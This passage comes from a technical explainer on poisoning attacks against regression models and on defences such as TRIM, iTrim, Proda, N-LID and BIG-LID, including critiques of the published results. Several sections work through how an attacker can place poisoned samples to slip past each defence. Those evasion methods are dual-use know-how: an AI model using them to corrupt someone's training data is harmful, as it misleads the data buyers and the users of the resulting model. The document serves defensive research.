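Both methods reduced the error on the two datasets with few features and increased it on the other three. Without poisoned samples, they predicted about as well as the ridge model, so the increases are not simply due to the methods being poorly suited to these datasets.

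RANSAC did better in Jagielski and colleagues' tests, cutting the MSE on poisoned house prices from 60 times the clean value to 4.66 times. But they reported the lowest MSE from five group sizes, and they used the true number of poisoned samples to decide which models to accept. A buyer wouldn't know the best group size or the number of poisoned samples.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed their own defence, TRIM, for deliberate attacks. It assumes that the buyer knows how many of the N samples are honest. If that number is n, the aim is to find the n samples that a single model can fit best:

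minimise L(D_I, θ) over θ and I, where I contains exactly n samples

Here D_I is the part of the dataset that the algorithm keeps. A program cannot try every possible subset, since there are about 10²⁷⁰ ways to choose 1,000 samples out of 1,250. TRIM instead alternates between two easier problems:

1. Pick n samples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every sample in the whole dataset, including those left out.
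3. Keep the n samples with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to those samples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling.

Choosing the samples with the smallest residuals cannot raise the loss, and neither can refitting the model to them. Because the number of subsets is finite, the procedure must stop. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds, and about 0.02 seconds on the house price dataset.

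A trimmed sample has no influence on the next fit, however unusual its features are. This gives TRIM an advantage over Huber's loss if it trims the right samples.

In the ten-sample example, the line fitted to all the samples misses the poisoned one by 0.73 and the worst-fitting honest one, at x = 1, by only 0.27. A buyer who drops the worst-fitting sample therefore removes the poisoned one. Refitting to the other nine gives y = x, which fits them exactly.

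### What the theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do to the best trimmed fit, meaning the model that solves the minimisation problem above. With r = p/n, the ratio of poisoned to honest samples, there is a set of (1 − r)n honest samples on which that model satisfies

MSE ≤ L_clean / (1 − r)

where L_clean is the training loss of a model fitted to the honest data alone. The only requirement is that r is below 1, so that most of the samples are honest. The theorem makes no assumption about how the honest data are distributed or how the attacker chose the poisoned samples.

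The proof starts from the fact that the n honest samples are one of the subsets the minimisation could choose, so the best trimmed fit has a loss no higher than L_clean. The subset it chooses has n samples, at most p of them poisoned, so at least n − p are honest. Even if those honest samples account for all of the squared error, dividing it by n − p instead of n raises the average by a factor of at most n/(n − p), which equals 1/(1 − r).

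With 1,000 honest and 250 poisoned samples, the poisoning rate is 20 per cent, r is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. By the theorem, the MSE on some set of 750 honest samples is then at most a third above the clean loss. Jagielski and colleagues give a factor of 1.25 for 20 per cent, but they mean an r of 20 per cent, which is a poisoning rate of 16.7 per cent. For ridge regression and LASSO, L_clean also includes the penalty on the weights, which loosens the limit.

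The theorem covers only 750 of the 1,000 honest samples, and the model can be badly wrong on the other 250. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the 750 should be close to the error on all 1,000, because all honest samples come from the same distribution. This would follow if the 750 were chosen at random, but they are the honest samples that survived the trimming, so they are likely to be the ones the possibly poisoned model fits best.

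For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 honest house sales are for houses with a pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, prices average 0.6 with a pool and 0.4 without, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. An attacker adds 250 false sales of houses with a pool, all priced at 0.2. If the model keeps the honest sales and drops the false ones, its MSE is 0.01. If it keeps the false sales and drops the honest ones with a pool, the MSE falls to 0.0075, because the false prices are identical.

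The best trimmed fit therefore predicts 0.2 for every house with a pool. The theorem still holds, because the model is accurate for the 750 houses without a pool. The model's MSE on all 1,000 honest sales is 0.05, five times the clean value. If only 20 of the houses had a pool, the attacker could distort the predictions for that group in the same way with 20 false sales, a poisoning rate of 2 per cent.

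### When trimming drops the wrong samples

The theorem applies to the best trimmed fit, which TRIM may not find. Like the attacker's step-by-step search, TRIM can stop at a solution that no single step improves, even though a much better one exists.

Suppose the attacker adds four copies of (1, 0) to the nine honest samples on the line y = x. The line fitted to all thirteen samples has a slope of 0.15 and predicts 0.40 at x = 1. Each poisoned sample misses this fitted line by 0.40, while the honest samples at x = 1 and x = 0.875 miss it by 0.60 and 0.50. A buyer who knows that four samples are poisoned and drops the four with the largest residuals discards both of those honest samples and only two of the poisoned ones. The table shows TRIM's steps from there until it stops.

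| Samples kept | Slope | MSE on the samples kept | MSE on the nine honest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 0.15 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Seven honest (x = 0 to 0.75), two poisoned | 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.134 |
| Six honest (x = 0 to 0.625), three poisoned | −0.13 | 0.050 | 0.215 |
| Five honest (x = 0 to 0.5), four poisoned | −0.19 | 0.027 | 0.266 |

In the third row, five samples tie for the last four places, but TRIM ends with the same line whichever four it keeps. The loss that TRIM minimises falls in every round, while the error on the honest samples rises. The final model's error on those samples is more than twice that of the undefended model, and TRIM has kept every poisoned sample. Keeping the nine honest samples would have given a loss of zero.

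The poisoning rate in this example is 31 per cent, higher than researchers usually test. Using three poisoned samples instead of four lowers the rate to 25 per cent. The first trim still discards the honest sample at x = 1 and keeps one poisoned sample, but the second fit is good enough for the next trim to remove all three poisoned samples.

The outcome also depends on which nine of the thirteen samples TRIM starts with. Of the 715 possible choices, the 37 that include at most one poisoned sample all lead to the line y = x. A buyer who ran TRIM 60 times from random starts and kept the result with the lowest loss would therefore have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding the right line.

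Restarting helps much less with a large dataset, because the random starts are all alike. With 900 honest and 400 poisoned samples in the same positions, a random selection of 900 would nearly always contain between 260 and 295 poisoned ones. The first fit would be close to the fit to the whole dataset, and TRIM would go wrong in the same way almost every time.

### The order of the rows

In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, TRIM's MSE was at most 1 per cent higher than the clean model's for every attack, model and dataset. For LASSO on house prices, it was 6.42 per cent lower. Among the other defences, RANSAC's MSE was up to 75 times TRIM's, and Huber regression's was up to about 1,295 times TRIM's.

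Weerasinghe and colleagues could not reproduce this, and they found the likely reason in the published code. The code stored the honest samples first and added the poisoned ones at the end. TRIM should have started from a random selection, but the code started from the first n rows, which were exactly the honest samples that TRIM was supposed to find. TRIM also succeeds from that start in the thirteen-sample example, because the first fit is y = x and only the poisoned samples have residuals above zero.

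Weerasinghe and colleagues then shuffled the rows and ran TRIM again. Compared with an undefended ridge model, TRIM lowered the MSE under the two versions of the attack by 38 and 70 per cent on house prices, and by 86 and 62 per cent on the computer hardware data, which has six features. On the loan data the reduction was less than 2 per cent, and on the simulated radio transmissions TRIM raised the MSE by 32 and 7 per cent.

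These percentages compare TRIM with a poisoned model, so they do not show how close it came to the clean one. Weerasinghe and colleagues also write that the attacks raised the undefended model's MSE on house prices by 25.6 and 14.56 per cent. If so, a 70 per cent reduction would leave TRIM with about a third of the clean model's error, which is hardly plausible. The increases may instead be multiples, in which case a 38 per cent reduction could still leave the error many times higher than the clean value.

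Weerasinghe and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence, which had a lower error than TRIM on the three datasets with the most features. But this objection does not depend on their results, because anyone can check the order of the rows in the published code.

TRIM can still work against some attacks despite the row-order problem. Müller and colleagues mixed the poisoned samples into the training data at random and found TRIM effective against Flip on their 26 datasets. Flip's false labels are so far from the genuine ones that even a poor first fit gives them large residuals. The "within 1 per cent" result is therefore unreliable for an attack that also chooses its features to influence the fit.

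### Fitting in fewer directions

Having many features causes trouble partly because honest data seldom vary in all of them independently. Large houses tend to have more rooms, more bathrooms and bigger garages, so a few combined measures may capture most of the differences between houses. A poisoned sample with an unusual combination of values can shift the model in a direction that few honest samples constrain.

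Older methods for this problem relied on strong assumptions, such as independent features and well-behaved noise. Jagielski and colleagues tested one of these methods, by Chen and others, on real data that did not meet those assumptions, and its MSE was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model.

In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (2017), Liu, Li and colleagues proposed a method with a weaker requirement. It assumes only that the table of features is close to a low-rank matrix, meaning one built from a small number of directions. The method first estimates those directions in a way that limits the influence of corrupted rows. It then fits a regression to the samples' positions along them, repeatedly keeping only the n samples with the smallest residuals, as TRIM does.

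Liu and colleagues prove performance guarantees under this assumption, and report lower prediction error and shorter running times than earlier methods. With ten directions instead of 275 features, the average leverage of 840 samples would fall from 0.33 to about 0.01. But Jagielski and colleagues, who include three of the 2017 paper's four authors, write that real data do not usually satisfy the assumption. They designed TRIM to work without it.

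Reducing the number of directions also gives no protection against false labels on ordinary features. Flip copies its features from genuine samples, so its samples lie in the same few directions as the genuine ones. Trimming fails even in the thirteen-sample example, which has only one feature.

### Finding the number to drop

TRIM and the low-rank method both require the number of honest samples as an input. A buyer seldom knows this number, and Weerasinghe and colleagues criticise the methods for requiring it, as do Müller and colleagues. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true number in their tests.

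Müller and colleagues tested how TRIM performs when the guessed poisoning rate is wrong. They poisoned three datasets, including the Warfarin data, at a rate of 4 per cent and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10 per cent. The error on separate test data was lowest when the guess was right. Lower guesses left poisoned samples in the training set, and higher ones made TRIM discard honest samples needed for training. A buyer with 10,000 honest and 204 poisoned samples who drops 20 per cent to be safe loses at least 1,837 honest samples, and these will tend to be the unusual cases.

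Their own defence, iTrim, estimates the number from the training loss, meaning the error on the samples that TRIM keeps:

1. Choose a highest plausible share of poisoned samples and a series of evenly spaced guesses from zero up to it.
2. Run TRIM once for each guess and record the training loss.
3. Choose the first guess at which the loss differs from the previous one by less than a small threshold.
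4. Return the samples that TRIM keeps for that guess.

This works because samples with very large residuals account for most of the training loss. While any of them remain, each increase in the guess removes some and lowers the loss sharply. Once they are gone, TRIM starts to remove honest samples with ordinary residuals and the loss falls only slowly, so the graph of the loss bends at the true number. In the ten-sample example, the loss is 0.073 if TRIM drops no samples, and zero if it drops one or two. The rule in step 3 would choose two, one more than necessary, because the loss first stays the same between one and two. In a large dataset, dropping the honest samples removed in one extra step does little harm.

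Müller and colleagues set the threshold at 0.001, for labels scaled from 0 to 1, and found that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well. On the Warfarin data with 2 per cent Flip samples, iTrim reduced the median dosing error from 11.07 to 8.51, compared with 8.49 without poisoning. Support vector regression recovered least, with its error falling from 12.52 to 11.19, compared with 10.85 without poisoning. Across the 26 datasets, iTrim consistently beat a version of TRIM that assumed 14 per cent poison, especially when the true poisoning rate was much lower. One run took 1.6 minutes on average.

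All these tests of iTrim used Flip, whose extreme labels produce a very clear kink. An attacker can avoid a kink by adding samples close to the honest data. In the earlier example, where the attacker adds 100 labels of 0.85 to 900 honest samples, the poisoned residuals are about 0.11, hardly more than the honest noise of 0.1, so the training loss shows nothing unusual.

Proda, the defence in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, combines the random groups of RANSAC with the trimming of TRIM. It fits a model to each of many small random groups, keeps the n samples closest to each model, refits to those, and chooses the set with the lowest MSE. The buyer draws enough groups to be almost certain that at least one contains no poisoned samples. If each group has g samples, the number of groups needed for a failure probability of 0.00001 is

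number of groups = log(0.00001) / log(1 − (1 − ε)^g)

The paper recommends that a buyer who does not know the poisoning rate assume 20 per cent. In its tests, this worked even when the true rate was only 4 per cent, but assuming too low a rate did not work. For LASSO on house prices with a true rate of 20 per cent, the MSE after Proda was 0.075 when the buyer assumed 10 per cent and 0.005 when the buyer assumed 20 per cent. The MSE for the clean data was 0.03.

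The two papers measured different things, so this need not contradict Müller and colleagues' finding that guessing too high does harm. Proda's MSE comes from the samples that the defence kept. Dropping more of the worst-fitting samples lowers that figure whether they are poisoned or honest, which is also why it can fall below the clean value. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, so only their result shows how much overestimating harms predictions on new cases.

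Proda also becomes too slow to be practical as the number of features grows, because each group needs at least one more sample than there are features. The paper's tests of the defence used only the first three to eight features of each dataset. The table gives the number of groups the formula requires.

| Samples per group | Groups if ε = 2% | Groups if ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the minimum for 5 features) | 6 | 38 |
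| 50 | 26 | about 807,000 |
| 276 (the minimum for 275 features) | about 3,000 | about 6 × 10²⁷ |

The paper's main argument for Proda is that its running time has a known limit, while TRIM could in theory go through an enormous number of subsets before stopping. In practice, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda with groups of 50 took more than 13 minutes at an assumed poisoning rate of 20 per cent. With all 275 house-price features, a buyer who assumes 20 per cent, as advised, could never finish the calculation. Assuming 2 per cent makes it feasible, with 3,000 groups of 276 samples, but if the true rate is 20 per cent, all of those groups will almost certainly contain poisoned samples.

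## Weighting samples by the geometry of their neighbourhood

Huber regression and TRIM rely on each sample's residual, which comes from a fitted model that the poisoned samples may already have distorted. Weerasinghe and colleagues propose a defence for crowd-sourced data, N-LID, that avoids this problem. It gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on how the sample lies among its nearest neighbours, then trains an ordinary regression model on the weighted samples.

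### Estimating dimension from distances

A table of house sales may have 274 features, but the houses do not vary in 274 independent ways. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data fill around one particular sample. It does so by measuring how fast neighbours accumulate with distance. If the data lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface the number grows fourfold, and in a solid eightfold. A sample with 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2 therefore has a local dimension of

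ln(40/10) / ln(2/1) = 2

The formal definition uses F(r), the probability that another sample lies within distance r:

LID = limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to 0

If F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ, this limit is m. With real data, a program has to estimate the limit from the distances r₁ to r_k between the sample and its k nearest neighbours:

estimated LID = 1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_max / rᵢ)]

where r_max is the largest of the k distances. For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the logarithms are 1.61, 0.92, 0.51, 0.22 and 0. Their average is 0.65, so the estimate is 1.53. The true value for a line is 1, and the estimate is too high because it uses only five neighbours. With 100 evenly spaced neighbours it would be 1.03. On a flat surface, the same five neighbours would typically lie at distances of about 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24, and the estimate would be 3.07, exactly twice as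 high.

The LID estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances, so a sample whose neighbours lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 also has an estimated LID of 1.53.

### Comparing a sample with its neighbours

Some parts of a dataset naturally have a higher LID than others, so Weerasinghe and colleagues compare each sample with those around it:

N-LID = average LID of the k nearest neighbours / LID of the sample itself

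An honest sample in a uniform region has an N-LID close to 1. *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019), a doctoral thesis that contains the same study, gives an example from the house-price data. A poisoned sample has a LID of 5.22 and its ten nearest neighbours average 15.07, so its N-LID is 2.89. Seven of those neighbours have LIDs between 13 and 27. The other three have LIDs close to 5 and may well be poisoned too.

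In the house-price data, poisoned samples generally had a higher N-LID than unpoisoned ones, although the two groups overlapped. The defence therefore gives less weight to samples with a high N-LID.

### Turning the ratios into weights

The first version of the defence needs examples of poison. The data buyer estimates how N-LID is distributed among honest samples and among poisoned ones, and divides the first probability by the second at each sample's own value. A low ratio means that the sample looks more like the poisoned group. The buyer scales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and fits a smooth curve through them, which gives the weight

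β = ½ [1 − tanh(a · N-LID − b)]

where a and b come from the fit. To get the two distributions, Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest simulating an attack, relying on earlier experience, or having an expert sort part of the dataset into poisoned and honest samples. A simulated attack helps only if it resembles the real one, and an expert faces the same problems as any other reviewer. They treat this version as a baseline.

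The second version needs no examples. The buyer scales the N-LID values so that the lowest becomes v = 0 and the highest v = 1, and sets the weight to

β = 1 − (2v − v²)^0.5

This curve is a quarter circle that falls steeply at first, so even samples with a fairly low N-LID lose much of their weight. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried a straight line and a concave curve, which protects honest samples better but leaves more weight on poisoned ones.

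| Scaled N-LID (v) | Convex weight | Straight line (1 − v) | Concave weight (1 − v²) | Straight line as printed (1/v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows an error in the paper. The paper describes all three functions as falling from 1 for the lowest N-LID to 0 for the highest, but prints the linear one as 1/v, which isn't linear and never falls below 1. The formula that fits the description is 1 − v. The thesis has the same error, which does not affect the convex version.

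Either set of weights then goes into the ridge regression loss:

L(w, b) = (1/N) Σ βᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

In the ten-sample example, giving the poisoned sample a weight of 0.1 would bring the slope back from 0.61 to 0.95. Any learner that accepts weighted samples, including a neural network, can use this method.

### Results on five datasets

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the defence against the optimisation attack on five datasets with 125 to 840 training samples. They used poisoning rates up to 20 per cent and averaged the results over five splits of the data. The table shows the change in average MSE relative to an undefended ridge model. The first figure in each pair is for labels that started at 0 or 1, and the second is for labels that started at 1 − y.

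| Dataset | Features | Training samples | Weights learned from examples of poison | Convex weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | 840 | −87% / −84% | −67% / −68% |
| Radio transmissions (simulated) | 111 | 502 | −21% / −29% | +0.3% / −4% |
| Loans | 88 | 840 | −8% / −5% | −12% / −9% |
| Electricity grid (simulated) | 12 | 840 | −4% / −1% | −3% / −0.1% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | 125 | −81% / −72% | −76% / −77% |

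The convex weights did better than the straight line and the concave curve, with an average MSE 58 per cent lower on house prices and 9 per cent lower on loans. They also beat TRIM in five of the six tests on the three datasets with the most features. The exception was the milder attack on house prices, where TRIM cut the MSE by 70 per cent. Without an attack, the convex weights reduced accuracy only slightly. Weerasinghe and colleagues say this is because honest samples in these datasets repeat much of the same information, so the model can do without some of them.

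They argue that the method works less well with few features because LID can then vary less, and the values of honest and poisoned samples overlap. On the electricity grid data, which has 12 features, the values did overlap heavily. But on the computer hardware data, which has only six features, the convex weights cut the error by more than they did on the house price data. The gain on the grid data may instead have been small because the attack did little damage there.

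The test conditions were also easier than those a data buyer would face. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe a buyer with no clean data, but they tuned the learners' settings by cross-validation on clean data. The attacker knew the training data and the regression algorithm, but chose the poisoned samples to harm an undefended model. The tests therefore do not show how N-LID performs against an attacker who expects it, even though the researchers warn against relying on secrecy.

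### How much damage the defence repaired

The paper reports that the attack raises the undefended model's MSE on house prices by 25.6 per cent. This figure is already hard to reconcile with TRIM's results, and it does not fit N-LID's either. Completely undoing such an attack would lower the MSE by only 20 per cent, but the reported reductions are 67 and 87 per cent. The loan data have the same problem, since undoing a rise of 0.5 per cent cannot produce a reduction of 12 per cent.

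The charts in Weerasinghe's thesis suggest that the rises are multiples, not percentages. The average MSE axis runs only to 0.025 in the chart comparing the weighting schemes, but to 0.15 in one that includes undefended models on house prices. The thesis reports that all the methods had similar errors without an attack, so the undefended error must have grown many times, which fits a rise of 25.6 times the clean value.

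On this reading, the defence leaves much of the damage in place. If the undefended error rose steadily from the clean value to 26.6 times that value as the poisoning rate went from 0 to 20 per cent, its average would be 13.8 times the clean value. A cut of 67 per cent would leave that average at about 4.6 times the clean value, and a cut of 87 per cent at about 1.8 times.

### The radio case study

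The simulated radio data represent a security problem in which a network of cheap radio receivers listens for transmissions in an area and gives each source a risk score from 0 (ordinary civilian traffic) to 1 (a hostile "rogue agent"). Because the messages are encrypted, the model can use only their outward characteristics. For each source, the three nearest receivers record the duration, length and spacing of its messages, averaged over each of twelve five-minute periods. These 108 features, plus the carrier frequency, bandwidth and bit rate, make 111 in total. Rogue agents who know that the network is collecting training data can poison the model by changing how they transmit during that time.

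At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the stronger attack changed the risk scores of 10.78 per cent of sources by 50 per cent, and those of 45.51 per cent by at least 10 per cent. With the defence, no source's score rose by more than 10 per cent. However, this result comes from the version of the defence that had examples of poisoned data, and the convex weights hardly changed the average error on this dataset. The result also covers only increases, whereas a rogue agent would want its own score to fall.

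Weerasinghe and colleagues also trained neural networks on samples poisoned to harm a ridge model. When the defence weighted the samples, the networks' error barely changed as the poisoning rate rose to 20 per cent. These weights again came from the version of the defence that needs examples.

### Poisoned samples that keep their weight

Weerasinghe and colleagues say that their defence "makes no assumptions of the attacker". Unlike TRIM, the convex version does not need the poisoning rate, which is a real advantage. But it does assume that poisoned samples have a lower LID than their neighbours. The researchers chose lower rather than higher after seeing how the optimisation attack affected N-LID.

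A small example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose a dataset has one feature, and the honest samples lie at every whole number in a long run ending at 0. The buyer uses the five nearest neighbours, and the attacker adds samples from 11 onwards.

| Samples the attacker adds | LID of the poisoned samples | Average LID of their neighbours | N-LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 11 | 6.71 | 1.57 | 0.23 |
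| Three, at 11, 11.1 and 11.2 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 1.11 to 1.12 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Ten, from 11 to 11.9 | 1.33 to 1.66 | 1.57 to 1.66 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The defence works as intended against the group of three. Each poisoned sample has two neighbours very close by and three far away, so it has a low LID and a high N-LID, and its convex weight is below 0.01, compared with about 0.7 for an honest sample in the middle of the line. The poisoned house sale in the thesis, with three similar neighbours out of ten, fits this pattern. An attack that pushes many samples towards the same corners of the feature space would tend to produce such groups.

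A lone poisoned sample has the opposite effect. All its neighbours are about equally far away, so its LID is high and its N-LID is the lowest in the dataset. The convex formula gives it the full weight of 1 and an honest sample in the middle of the line only 0.03, so in this example the defence makes the attack much worse.

The group of ten goes unnoticed because each member's five nearest neighbours all belong to the group. LID does not depend on the overall scale of the distances, so the members have the same LID values as honest samples near the end of the line.

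An attacker can also exploit the scaling of the weights, which depends on the highest N-LID in the dataset. Suppose he adds the group of three at one end of the line and four almost identical samples, a millionth apart, at the same distance from the other end. The four have an N-LID of about 6, so they get the lowest weights. The N-LIDs of the other three are now moderate relative to the highest, so their weights rise from below 0.01 to between 0.34 and 0.38.

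### How many neighbours to use

The number of neighbours, k, determines which groups the defence can detect. Weerasinghe and colleagues tuned k between 10 and 99. A small k makes the LID estimate noisy. The estimate's typical random error is about a third of its value at k = 10 and a tenth at k = 99. A large k reduces the noise but includes samples that are not really local. In the computer hardware data, 99 neighbours would be most of the training set.

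A fixed k becomes easier to defeat as the dataset grows. If a buyer has 10,000 honest samples, an attacker who supplies 2 per cent of the total has 204 samples. He can put them all in one place, where all of a sample's nearest neighbours would be poisoned even at k = 99.

The defence also takes longer on larger datasets, because it computes the distance between every pair of samples, about 350,000 distances for 840 samples and 5 billion for 100,000. It was fast on the small test datasets. The convex version was the fastest defence in eight of ten tests, and on house prices it took 11 to 13 times as long as plain ridge regression, compared with 20 to 23 times for TRIM. It computes the weights only once, while TRIM refits the model repeatedly.

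For larger datasets, Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest estimating each sample's LID within a random subset of the data. This could also help against large groups of poisoned samples. An attacker who supplied 2 per cent of the data would have about ten samples in a random batch of 500, too few to fill a neighbourhood of 20. If he knew the batch size, he could plan for this by spreading his samples out.

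### Whether labels count

The paper does not say outright whether the distances include the labels. It defines the distances between feature vectors, and mentions only attackers who alter features when explaining why the method works. But the algorithm summary lists features and labels together as the input to the N-LID calculation.

If the neighbourhood distances ignore labels, an attack that changes only labels leaves every weight unchanged. In the ten-sample example, the honest sample (1, 1) and the poisoned one (1, 0) have the same feature and neighbours, so they get the same weight. (The distance between them is zero, where the LID formula is undefined, so a program needs an extra rule for duplicates.) The weighting would also miss Flip, because Flip copies its features from genuine records.

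Including the labels would help little when there are many features. Suppose two houses differ in ten categories, such as roof type and neighbourhood, and the dataset stores each category as a set of yes-or-no columns. Each difference adds 2 to the squared distance, so the houses are √20 ≈ 4.47 apart. Labels range from 0 to 1, so including them adds at most 1 to the squared distance. The distance then rises to at most 4.58, an increase of 2.5 per cent. With few features the label would matter more, but a lone false label would move its sample away from all its neighbours. As with the sample at position 11, that raises its LID and therefore its weight.

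This seriously limits the defence in its intended setting. Contributors to KonIQ-10k and HelpSteer2 rated photographs and answers that the buyer had chosen. If the buyer calculated weights from the features alone, contributors could not change those weights.

### BIG-LID, an extension to nonlinear models

In 2021, *Closing the BIG-LID*, by Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, adapted the idea to nonlinear regression. BIG-LID stands for "Balanced Information Gaussian – Local Intrinsic Dimensionality". The model they attack converts the features into a larger set of nonlinear combinations and fits a ridge regression to those. The attacker starts from random honest samples and can move each value only a limited distance, so the poisoned samples stay fairly close to the honest data.

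They describe the contest as a zero-sum leader–follower game. The attacker moves first, choosing poisoned samples to maximise the model's error, and the buyer responds with the model that minimises it. A rational leader in such a game plans for the follower's response, but the attacker in the main experiments instead chooses the samples that do the most harm to an undefended model.

The defence works in rounds:

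1. Train a model on all the samples and measure its error on a separate validation set.
2. Calculate how much a small change to each training sample would change that error, and select the samples with the largest effect.
3. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the selected samples' LID values, and suspect any sample that probably belongs to the curve with the higher values.
4. Give all suspected samples the same low weight and retrain.
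5. Repeat with the samples not yet suspected, and finally return the model with the lowest validation error.

The second step makes the third more reliable. Suppose a sample's LID is three times as likely for a poisoned sample as for an honest one. If 10 per cent of the samples are poisoned, the sample has a 25 per cent chance of being poisoned. If the second step has raised the poisoned share to half, the chance is 75 per cent. The right number of samples to select therefore depends on the poisoning rate, which the buyer does not know.

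BIG-LID treats samples with a high LID as suspicious, while N-LID reduces the weight of samples whose LID is low compared with their neighbours'. The two papers used different attacks, which probably explains the difference. An attack that makes limited moves from random starting points is more likely to leave each poisoned sample on its own, like the single one at position 11. A buyer choosing between the two defences therefore has to guess how the attacker will arrange the samples.

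### How BIG-LID performed

*Closing the BIG-LID* reports tests on house prices, heart disease and the energy use of appliances. With 10 per cent poison, the MSE of an undefended model rose by 24.4 per cent on house prices, 28.8 per cent on heart disease and 7.4 per cent on appliances. With BIG-LID, the rise stayed below 5 per cent on house prices and appliances at poisoning rates of up to 6 per cent. BIG-LID beat the other defences, including DUTI, in most tests, but the paper did not compare it with N-LID. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression usually did worse than no defence.

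By the eightieth round, BIG-LID had flagged more than half of the poisoned samples. It found most of these early, while the number of honest samples it flagged kept growing steadily. Removing all the flagged samples raised the error, so the defence only reduces their weight. The nonlinear models depended on those honest samples more than the linear models in the N-LID tests did.

BIG-LID needs a validation set that represents the honest data, although the paper says it makes no assumptions about the attacker or the dataset. The defence uses this set to select samples and choose the final model. If the buyer takes the set from the same crowd, poisoned samples in it could make the defence favour a poisoned model. A clean validation set is a trusted set, and N-LID was supposed to remove the need for one.

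### An attacker who expects BIG-LID

*Closing the BIG-LID* also tests an attacker who tries to avoid a high LID. He maximises the model's error minus a penalty:

E − a Σ LID(xᵢ)

The sum covers the poisoned samples, and a sets how much the attacker cares about going unnoticed. With 10 per cent poison, this attack raised the MSE by less than 1 per cent on all three datasets. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks are impractical. It attributes the failure to changes in a sample's nearest neighbours as the sample moves, which make the direction of the next step unreliable.

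That conclusion goes too far. The paper compares the result with the ordinary attack's increases of 24, 7 and 29 per cent, which match its figures for the undefended model. The adaptive attack therefore seems to have done little damage even without a defence, perhaps because the penalty was too strong. Even if damaging samples exist, a search can miss them because it cannot find the right direction. The paper cites Athalye and others (2018) in support, but they state in their title that defences of this kind "give a false sense of security".

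An attacker doesn't need this kind of search to lower the LID of their samples. In the example with the line, adding two samples close to the lone one at position 11 reduces its LID from 6.71 to 0.54, which would hide it from BIG-LID but expose it to N-LID. With nine added samples, its LID is 1.53 and its N-LID is 1.04, and neither defence would treat it as suspicious.

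## What can be guaranteed without knowing the attacker

An attacker who expects N-LID or BIG-LID can arrange his samples so that neither defence flags them. A guarantee must therefore hold for every set of poisoned samples the attacker could send. Researchers have proved several such guarantees, but each rests on some assumption, so it matters which assumptions a data buyer can do without.

### What a defence can assume

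A defence can rely on assumptions about the attacker's share of the data, method or knowledge. It can also rely on assumptions about how the honest data are distributed, or on a trusted set of data. The table sorts some of the defences described earlier.

| Defence | Attacker's share | Attacker's method | Honest data | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | number of poisoned samples known | any | one model fits them well | no |
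| Low-rank regression | number of poisoned samples known | any | features vary in few directions | no |
| N-LID, convex weights | not needed | poisoned samples have a lower LID than their neighbours | LID varies little locally | no |
| BIG-LID | not needed | poisoned samples have a high LID | LID mostly lower | clean validation set |
| DUTI | not needed | few false labels | the model fits them | yes |

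Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are the easiest to drop. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the attacker knows the learner and the defence perfectly. They make no assumption about the attacker's method, because their proof uses the number of poisoned samples but not their values.

Dropping assumptions about the honest data weakens a defence's guarantee. TRIM's theorem, for example, assumes nothing about the honest data, but it bounds only the average error on part of that data. A buyer doesn't need a trusted set if most of the samples are honest. But every defence needs an assumption about the attacker's share of the samples, because none can work for every possible share.

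### Two lines and no way to choose

Suppose a buyer receives nine samples on the line y = x and nine on the line y = 1 − x, at the same values of x from 0 to 1. Either set could be honest, with the other sent by an attacker.

The buyer receives the same 18 samples in both worlds, so any algorithm that learns only from them gives the same answer in both. If it returns y = x, it is right in the first world and wrong in the second. Choosing by coin toss gives the right line only half the time. Least squares returns a compromise, the flat line y = 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at x = 1 in both worlds. Any prediction at x = 1 is off by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds, because the true values are 1 and 0.

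More data would not help, because 9,000 samples on each line would leave the same problem. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the same argument for estimating an average when half the data are fake.

If ten samples lay on y = x and eight on the other line, an algorithm could pick the larger group. That choice is right only if most samples are honest, which assumes a limit on the attacker's share. Even an honest majority is not always enough. In the earlier example of the houses with pools, an attacker with 20 per cent of the data outweighed the honest samples within one group of houses.

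### The breakdown point

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The average and least squares both have a breakdown point of zero, because a single sufficiently extreme value can move either one anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, the highest possible for any estimator that rises by a constant when that constant is added to every value.

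An estimate with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. The median of the numbers 1 to 9 is 5. If an attacker replaces 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a million each, he controls 44 per cent of the values and the median rises to 9. This is still within the honest range, but it is the highest honest value instead of the middle one. A buyer who wants good predictions therefore also needs to know how far a small share of poisoned samples can move the model.

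### Why some error remains

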